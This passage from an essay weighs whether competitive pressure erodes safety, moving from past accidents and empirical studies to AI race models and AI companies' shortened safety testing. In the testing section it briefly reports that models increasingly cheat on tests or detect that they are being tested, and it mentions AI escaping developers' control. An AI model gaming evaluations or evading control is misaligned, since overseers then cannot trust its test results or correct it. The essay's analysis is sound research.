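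News reports after the crash said that Uber's engineers had been preparing a demonstration for their new chief executive and hoped to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of the year. Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, was well ahead of them. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the main cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for weak oversight. The statement did not blame the pressure on Uber's engineers, so this case has the least official support of the four for blaming haste.

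### Drifting towards the edge

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general explanation for accidents like these. He pictured an organisation's everyday work as a point moving inside three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if the work crosses the first, staff are overloaded if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push the work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pushes tend to move it towards the third, which is hard to see until the work crosses it.

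Multiple safeguards make this drift harder to notice. In an invented example, a company faces 20 hazards a year and has three independent safeguards, each of which misses one hazard in ten. An accident happens only if every remaining safeguard misses the same hazard.

| Safeguards in use | Average time between accidents | Chance of a year without one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 years | 98% |
| 2 | 5 years | 82% |
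| 1 | 6 months | 12% |

A manager who drops the first safeguard makes accidents ten times as common, but sees the saving at once and will probably see no accident in the following year. A second manager may then drop another safeguard without knowing that the first is gone.

Uber's car fits this description. A second operator, Volvo's automatic braking or an immediate response from Uber's software might each have saved Herzberg. Each decision to remove or delay a safeguard was defensible only if the others worked, and together these decisions left her life dependent on one bored operator. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described something similar at NASA, where small risks accepted to meet the schedule added up until managers no longer knew the total risk.

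Vaughan's account concerns visible warnings that people learn to accept, such as damaged O-rings and falling foam. A rule against reclassifying these anomalies could have helped. The drift Rasmussen describes may produce no warning, in which case a company has to check regularly which safeguards still work. His model is hard to test because it does not specify beforehand where the boundary is, so anyone can claim after an accident that the organisation had crossed it.

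### What the accidents leave out

All four cases are known because they ended in deaths, so they can't show how often haste leads to disaster. The Manhattan Project was also rushed, and it achieved its goal. NASA also designed a mission to rescue two stranded satellites and flew it successfully in November 1984, within ten months. The Presidential Commission praised that mission but warned that such efforts took staff and money from other work.

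A faster pace does not always mean more danger. NASA flew eight shuttle missions in 1997 without losing one, but only five in 2002, the year before the Columbia accident. In both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, the important factor seems to have been whether the schedule left enough people and time to investigate problems.

Sometimes an accident interrupts a rushed project, so no one learns whether the haste would have caused harm. In 1986 NASA was preparing to carry a rocket stage called Centaur, full of volatile fuel, inside the shuttle. Each of its two missions had to leave by early June or wait a year for the planets to line up again. NASA granted several safety waivers and left out improvements it had planned for a later version. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million for safety and operational improvements to the two Centaurs. Without the accident,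 they might have flown safely as they were, or they might have caused another disaster.

### Comparing many firms

Studies that follow many firms, including those with no disasters, avoid choosing cases by how they ended. In a 1990 study of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, the economist Nancy Rose tested whether an airline's profit margin predicted its accidents in the following year. Using earlier profits matters because an accident can itself cause a loss. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the link was stronger among the smaller carriers.

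This evidence is about shortage of money, which is not the same as competition. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, letting them compete freely on fares and routes, and the accident rate kept falling. Better aircraft and air traffic control probably helped, so competition may still have slowed the improvement. But it did not cause the wave of crashes some people had feared.

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied a pressure that more closely resembles a deadline. Investment analysts forecast the earnings of American companies, and a company's share price can fall sharply when it misses the forecast even slightly. Companies that only just reach their forecasts are more likely to have strained to do so. In a 2017 paper, Caskey and Ozel therefore compared workplace injury rates at companies that met or just beat their forecasts with rates at companies that missed or comfortably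 beat them.

Injuries and illnesses were roughly 5% to 15% more common in these companies. If 400 of a company's 10,000 workers would normally be hurt in a year, that would mean 20 to 60 extra cases. The companies had also given their employees more work and cut spending that managers could easily postpone, which may be how the pressure caused the injuries.

The other group includes companies that did worse than these and companies that did better, so general financial health can't easily explain the result. The comparison's main weakness is that employers report their own injuries. If managers under pressure also hide some injuries, the real effect is larger than the measured one.

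In a 2014 study of American nuclear power, Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved, after reactors were sold to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. Price-regulated utilities had sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to such companies from the late 1990s, and critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman used difference-in-differences to compare these reactors with the others on measures including unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious violations of safety rules.

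Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these sales raised the reactors' operating performance by about 10%, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down, so the new owners were not simply running the plants less intensively. Some fast software teams seem to achieve a similar combination of more output and equal or better safety.

### Why pressure harms safety in some industries

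Part of the difference is who pays when something goes wrong. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1 million in sales each day it is shut down. A regulated utility could often recover much of its costs through its prices, but an owner selling in a competitive market loses the money. Competition therefore gave owners a direct reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. An airline close to bankruptcy, by contrast, may postpone maintenance to help it survive this year, because it has little left to lose from an accident next year.

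Caskey and Ozel's results fit this explanation. The link between earnings pressure and injuries was stronger where insurance premiums depended less on injury claims, so that employers paid less of the cost. It was also stronger among companies that did less business with the government and in industries with fewer union members, where workers may find it harder to refuse dangerous work.

The people responsible also have to see problems soon enough to learn from them. A badly maintained pump can shut down a reactor within weeks. MCAS was in service for 17 months before its first fatal crash, because it was dangerous mainly when a sensor failed. Shuttle engineers saw O-ring damage much sooner, but each safe landing made it look less serious.

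Finally, nuclear plants have an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. The FAA formally had similar power over Boeing but depended on Boeing's employees for much of its information, and Arizona barely supervised Uber's tests.

Even a veto may fail if its holder depends on the people who want to go ahead. The night before Challenger's launch, the NASA manager who was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch also said he would not go against it. So Thiokol could have stopped the flight by repeating its recommendation, but NASA was one of its most important customers.

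Hausman's nuclear results are also limited to problems common enough to measure, such as shutdowns, fires and radiation doses. Major accidents are so rare that a few years of data could not reveal even a doubling of the risk. Competitive owners have good reason to prevent the small faults that cost them sales every year, but this may do less to protect against a disaster that most of them will never see.

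## Why might competing AI developers spend too little on safety?

Like nuclear operators, AI developers could face rare disasters as well as everyday faults. Economists and other researchers have built formal models in which developers race each other and risk causing such a disaster. Most predict that developers will take more risk than they would if they decided together. The models differ on how much more, and on whether extra money or information helps. Researchers have done little to test the models on real people.

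### The basic argument

The argument has three premises: being first pays, safety work costs speed, and a catastrophe harms everyone no matter who causes it.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why being first might benefit a company. Users' questions and corrections help a company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers who have taught an AI assistant their habits would have to teach a new one if they switched. These advantages may be modest, since some economists think companies soon learn most of what they can from user data.

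*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states the second premise, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The premise must be true of some safety measures, such as long tests before a release, but it is less clearly true of safety work that also makes the product better.

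The third premise matters because a company that takes a risk gets all the benefit of moving faster but bears only part of the harm. If its rivals are taking the same risk anyway, the company may be harmed even if it is cautious.

Many people conclude that AI companies or countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and disputes this view. Whether the view is right depends on the size of the gains and losses, which researchers try to make explicit in the formal models.

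### How a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Three quantities determine what happens:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, μ.
- The safety level, *s*, is how careful a team chooses to be, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI causes no disaster if the team wins.
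- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and one leads by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth almost *s* − Δ to it, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to cut its own safety and overtake as long as

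*s* − Δ ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth nearly 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for letting the leader win, so the follower would overtake.

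The table shows the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of enmity.

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The leader always wins in this model, so all the danger comes from the threat that the follower might overtake. Two excellent teams that are nearly level are more dangerous than two mediocre teams that are far apart. The model's percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure capability and safety on the same scale.

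### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. If capability ranges from 0 to 2, the average gap between the top two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The table below shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
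|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams behave most safely when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know its position gains little on average by cutting safety, whereas a team that knows it has a close rival has a strong reason to cut it. But knowing every team's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. If capability ranges only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is 56% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both.

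Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it slightly safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) question the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. In their model, a lead only improves a team's odds of winning. Sharing information can then reduce the danger, because teams compete less when they discover that one is far ahead. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead nearly guarantees a win.

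In a model of the AI race where the losers' systems can also cause a disaster, the race becomes riskier the more those systems contribute to the danger. This is because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and because every team can rely on the others for some of the safety.

AI companies seem closer to this second model, since a company that finishes behind a rival can still sell its product. Not knowing how much progress a rival has made can also make people hurry. Emery and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worries remained until the first test. The government went ahead partly because it didn't know how much progress Germany had made.

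### Dividing resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety, whereas teams in the models above have no budgets. When more firms share the same total, they use more of it for speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

A simple invented example shows why. Several firms share 900 chips equally, and each divides its chips between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the chips used for speed. If it wins, its chance of avoiding a disaster is the fraction of its own chips that it uses for safety. A firm benefits only if it wins and avoids a disaster. The results below assume that each firm makes the best choice given what the others do.

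| Firms | Chips used for speed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 33% |
| 3 | 360 | 40% |
| 5 | 400 | 44% |

A firm has more reason to use chips for speed when it has many rivals. If such a firm uses 10% more chips for speed, its small chance of winning rises by nearly 10% of its old value, because its own chips are such a small part of the total. With a single rival of equal size, its chance would rise by only about 5% of its old value.

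Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that its effect on the risk of disaster reverses at a critical number of firms. A firm can expect to gain from developing AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but when there are more, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

Extra resources reduce the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and increase it when there are more. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that firms with few competitors may use additional resources to improve safety as well as capability. This is probably because they have a valuable prize to protect, so it is worth spending money to make sure that winning doesn't end in disaster. The same money could therefore make a market of three firms safer but a market of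 thirty more dangerous.

It can be rational for a firm to stay in a race that will probably hurt it. Suppose five equal firms are racing, and there is a 60% chance that the winner causes a disaster in which every firm loses 100, including any that dropped out. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 100. Each firm can expect 0.4 × 100/5 − 0.6 × 100 = −52. A firm that drops out expects −60 if the others are just as dangerous without it, so it stays in. Leaving would be better only if it cut the risk of disaster to below 52%. All five would prefer that nobody raced, since each would then lose nothing.

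*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, which economists use to time investments. Under some conditions in the model, firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a loss. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region".

### Three labs and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much rivalry might speed up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides how much of its compute to use to make AI more capable. Moving slowly gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe in which all three labs would lose everything.

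The three labs get through this period in 18 months when they race. If a common rule set the same pace for all of them to maximise their combined payoff, it would take 69 months.

The difference comes from what each lab demands in return for waiting. Gan calls this the hurdle: the amount by which one more month of delay must lower the risk before a lab accepts it. For racing labs it is

hurdle = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

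Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the discount rate, which lowers the value of later payoffs by 0.25% a month. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. It is set at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Gan sets π, the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, at half.

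If three labs decide together under a common rule, the hurdle that a month's delay must clear by reducing risk is only the discount rate, 0.25%. If they decide separately, each lab counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest, and this raises the hurdle by 0.50 percentage points. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, bringing the hurdle to about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore requires a month's delay to remove about 33 times as much risk as the labs would require if they decided together.

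Gan also removes the contest and the shared hazard one at a time. "No shared hazard" in the table means each lab counts all the risk its own research creates. The duration in that row follows from Gan's formula.

| | Compute used for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No shared hazard | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
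| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher when labs race than when they follow a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap. If the shared hazard is removed first, the contest explains the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The average is 65%. Neither order is more correct, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores most of the danger is also more willing to chase the prize.

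These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs use half their compute for capability research, then set the contest sensitivity to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain an 18-month takeoff, not that competition would cause one. If a head start were worth half as much, the same labs would take about 29 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the contest would explain an average of 44% of the gap.

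The value of waiting is also an assumption. In Gan's calibration, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down if they learned nothing from safety research during a delay. The 69-month rule would nearly halt capability research, leaving it with about one chip in 1,700. A common rule limited to a one-year delay would take 30 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

In the main version of Gan's model, the race is faster when there are more labs. It takes about 28 months with two labs and less than 15 with four or five. The reason for the speedup differs from the one in Bueno de Mesquita's model, because Gan gives each new lab its own compute instead of dividing a fixed amount. With an extra lab, each lab has one more competitor to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger.

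If labs were required to do more safety work, they would partly offset the benefit by going faster, because the safety work makes speed less dangerous. If every lab had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the share used for capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. For a similar reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race.

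### Launching early or waiting for a rival to try

Rivalry affects when firms release products as well as how fast they develop them. Choi and colleagues consider two firms that can each launch a potentially unsafe product now or spend a period testing it first. A firm that launches first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows later. Testing catches some flaws, while a launch reveals whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for the harm and withdraws the product.

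Suppose the market is worth $100 million per period. There is a 10% chance that both firms' products have the same hidden flaw, and launching a flawed product costs $1 billion in liability, which the firms split if both launch. Testing would always find the flaw. The table shows one firm's expected profit over two periods, in millions of dollars, depending on how much of the market an early launcher keeps.

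| | Keeps 60%: rival waits | Keeps 60%: rival launches | Keeps 70%: rival waits | Keeps 70%: rival launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 45 | 36 | 45 | 27 |
| Firm launches early | 44 | 40 | 53 | 40 |

If the early launcher keeps 70%, each firm does better by launching early whatever its rival does. Both then earn $40 million instead of the $45 million they could have earned by testing first, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the early launcher keeps only 60%, a firm launches early only if it expects its rival to do the same. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". A credible assurance that the other firm will wait could be enough to prevent it.

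Competition can also make firms too cautious. If testing is unreliable and the firms use similar technology, one firm's launch shows the other whether its own product is safe. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, even though their combined earnings would be higher if both launched. As the probability of a flaw rises, firms in the model go from launching too early to launching too late. When the risk is high enough, no firm launches early, with or without competition.

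Premature launches are therefore most likely when the danger seems moderate. They are also more likely when the competing products are probably either both safe or both unsafe, because a firm gains most from launching first when its rival would also have had a good product to sell. This may apply to AI companies, which often use similar methods. But the model's assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage suits a faulty customer-service system better than an AI that has escaped its developers' control.

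### Can rivals stop together?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and respond. Each firm improves its technology until it decides to stop for good, and each improvement risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival had stopped. While the risk of disaster is below 3% a month, the firm may want to continue even if its rival has stopped. Once the risk passes 3%, the firm would rather stop, as long as its rival does too.

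If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and also prefer to stop. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, but firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so even firms that cooperate this well may accept much more risk than the public would want. A risk of 3% a month adds up to about 31% over a year.

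Cooperation becomes harder if firms learn about each other's decisions slowly or don't trust each other. If each thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, both race until a disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects the other to do. Learning sooner doesn't always help, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

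*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper, models two firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. In this model, both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist. Faster progress in safety research makes pausing more likely. A long delay between building a model and revealing it makes pausing harder to sustain, because a firm can secretly build a large lead before its rival can respond.

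This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other. A company may hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it may be able to slow down if it learns that the rival has done so. An agreement to slow down would depend on companies knowing whether their rivals have slowed down.

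Some AI leaders describe their own position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements were easy to make, since nobody expected the condition to be met, but they suggest that at least some leaders would rather cooperate than race.

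### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each participant playing a company that develops a technology. In every round, each participant chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved their company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately.

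The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and the two split the points if they were level. But winners could lose everything they had earned. This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending up with nothing.

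Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that people would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who generally disliked risk would make fewer unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. People behaved almost identically at both risk levels, although in the researchers' simplified analysis of the game, the best strategy starts with an unsafe choice at 60% and a safe one at 90%.

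The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. When two participants were level and one had just played safe, an unsafe move by the other multiplied the odds that the first would switch to unsafe development by about 1.8 to 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%.

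The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both participants had played safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development. This was barely significant in one full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a participant had just been unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimates instead linked being further ahead with more unsafe choices. Since the researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, some may be due to chance.

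The experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group of people who developed the technology alone. Participants' carelessness couldn't harm their opponents, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe on which much of the theory depends. The result about copying still fits the idea that one company's shortcuts encourage others to take them, although people who copy unsafe choices may also copy safe ones.

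Language models are a poor substitute for people in such research. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier models played a version of the same race and followed more extreme policies than the human participants did.

### Can safety win customers?

All these models assume a company gives something up when it works on safety. Anthropic has long promoted the opposite possibility, a "race to the top" in which a company succeeds by being safe and its competitors have to follow. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* lists ways this could happen. Companies can look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Forethought thinks it is unclear whether these effects would outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

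Extending Armstrong's model shows how much customer demand might help. Suppose customers reward safety enough to make up for half of the speed a developer loses by being safe. The follower then has to cut its safety level by twice as much to overtake, so the leader can be twice as safe and still stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If customers made up for all of the lost speed, no developer would gain by cutting safety.

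But customers can reward only the safety they notice. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* acknowledges that customers complain about unreliable models and that companies then hurry to fix them. A user soon notices when an assistant deletes files, but probably can't tell whether a company has cut the risk of losing control of a future model from 2% to 1%. Competition should therefore improve everyday reliability more than protection against rare disasters, much as it did for nuclear plants.

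### Would a leader slow down?

A company that is far ahead could use its lead to be more careful. The leader in Armstrong's model does this, as does the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's second model when the danger is high. In practice, though, a lead may be small or short-lived. If rivals release models of similar quality every few weeks, the leader can't slow down much without falling behind.

The models differ on how rivals would respond if one company slowed down. According to UChicago Harris, work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that a convincing commitment to caution should make competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up in response to slight restraint, depending on how large the prize is compared with what else they have at stake. With Gan's baseline numbers, slight restraint doesn't change their speed. Greater restraint slows them down, but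 only partly, so a single cautious lab achieves much less than a common rule.

The prisoner's dilemma may also assume the wrong payoffs, because racing may not be in a company's or country's interest. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. But people act on what they believe the payoffs are, so they may race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

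AI leaders may overestimate how bad losing would be, as structural biologists do, and these exaggerated fears could be dangerous. In Armstrong's model, how safely the leading developer acts depends on how much its follower minds losing, so the race becomes more dangerous if the follower wrongly believes that defeat would be a disaster.

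## What has competition done to safety work at AI companies?

The race models predict that companies with close rivals will spend too little on safety, and some of AI companies' actions since 2025 fit this prediction. OpenAI reportedly gave its safety testers less time, and both OpenAI and Anthropic made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. But in 2026 OpenAI halted training of its strongest models twice, and cancelled a new model on the day Anthropic launched one. Haste may have contributed to the two best-documented failures of this period, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

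### How often do new models come out?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. Over the following year it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, about one every ten weeks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks, Daily Sabah reported. Updates to an old model and releases of new ones are not quite comparable, so it is uncertain how much the pace rose.

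In September 2026, ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV. The main American companies launched or updated at least 10 to 12 in the same month. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*).

Counts like these overstate the amount of new development. The two models OpenAI released that day, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, were cheaper and faster versions of GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier in the month. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

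Frequent releases don't have to be hasty, as Mozilla found when it sped up Firefox releases. But if a company releases twice as many models, it has half the time to run the same safety tests on each one, unless it adds testers, chips or better tools.

Companies rarely say how they choose a launch date, so it is hard to tell how much competition rushes them. Rivalry does seem to affect what their researchers work on. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The company had tried the experiment after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

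### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times based its report on eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that tests were less thorough and that fewer resources went to reducing risks (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)).

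The comparison with GPT-4 makes the drop look especially large, because GPT-4 was a big step up from earlier models, whereas many later releases changed an existing model that OpenAI had already tested. But smaller releases wouldn't explain why the tests themselves became less thorough. Eight is also a good number of sources for a story of this kind, even though all of them were anonymous.

When a reporter asked about the article, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's new Preparedness Framework, its policy for risks of severe harm, which came out four days after the article. In it, OpenAI says it has built automated tests that can keep up with a "faster cadence" of releases, and that experts still examine some questions in depth. This is a reasonable reply if the automated tests find what a slower examination would. Ten days after the framework came out, OpenAI released an update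 to GPT-4o that had passed its automated tests but turned out to have a serious flaw.

Testers outside the companies describe similar problems. In July 2026 some told Axios that they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that companies often make several testers share one connection to a model and limit how much they can use it. Together, these limits make rare misbehaviour easier to miss. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 long tasks, and a tester can run 100 tasks a day. The tester has an 86% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once in 20 days, but only a 39% chance in five days. A company that wants to release sooner could make up for the lost time by letting the tester run 400 tasks a day.

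Besides having little time, testers need more compute for larger tests, and models increasingly cheat on tests or detect that they are being tested. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test around unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks the short deadlines, limited access and high costs all arise because companies let outsiders test their models voluntarily, so the outsiders have to stay on good terms with the companies. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators early access.

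Rapid progress can also make careful testing less useful, even when nobody cuts it short. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, and complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish (Anthropic (2026)). NASA had a similar problem when it reviewed Challenger's readiness before it had inspected the shuttle from the previous flight. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Testing less often could therefore make the tests better, but a model can change a great deal in six months.

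### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's updated framework contains a clause about competitors. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it promises to:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
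- keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's

A sensible argument for such a clause is that refusing to give dangerous instructions prevents little harm if anyone can already get them from a rival's model. The argument is much weaker for dangers that come from the model itself. If one model has already escaped its company's control, a second escaped model adds a new danger. And if every company adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

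Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would handle that risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

Anthropic's policy changed more fundamentally in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new version, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

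What Anthropic plans to do on its own differs greatly from what it recommends for the whole industry when AI could dramatically speed up AI research. On its own, it plans to keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, examine how its models behave, and publish reports that outsiders review. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that nobody, not even teams backed by the most powerful states or the developer's own chief executive, could use such a model to cause a catastrophe.

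Anthropic's main reason for giving up its earlier commitment is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the commitment in response to competition it expected.

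The company also gave other reasons for the change in its announcement. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some security measures were more than any single company could achieve, and the research organisation RAND judged the strictest security standard "currently not possible". A developer with no competitors would also face the security problem, but it could wait for a solution without losing customers.

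In an appendix, Anthropic promises to be more careful in three situations.

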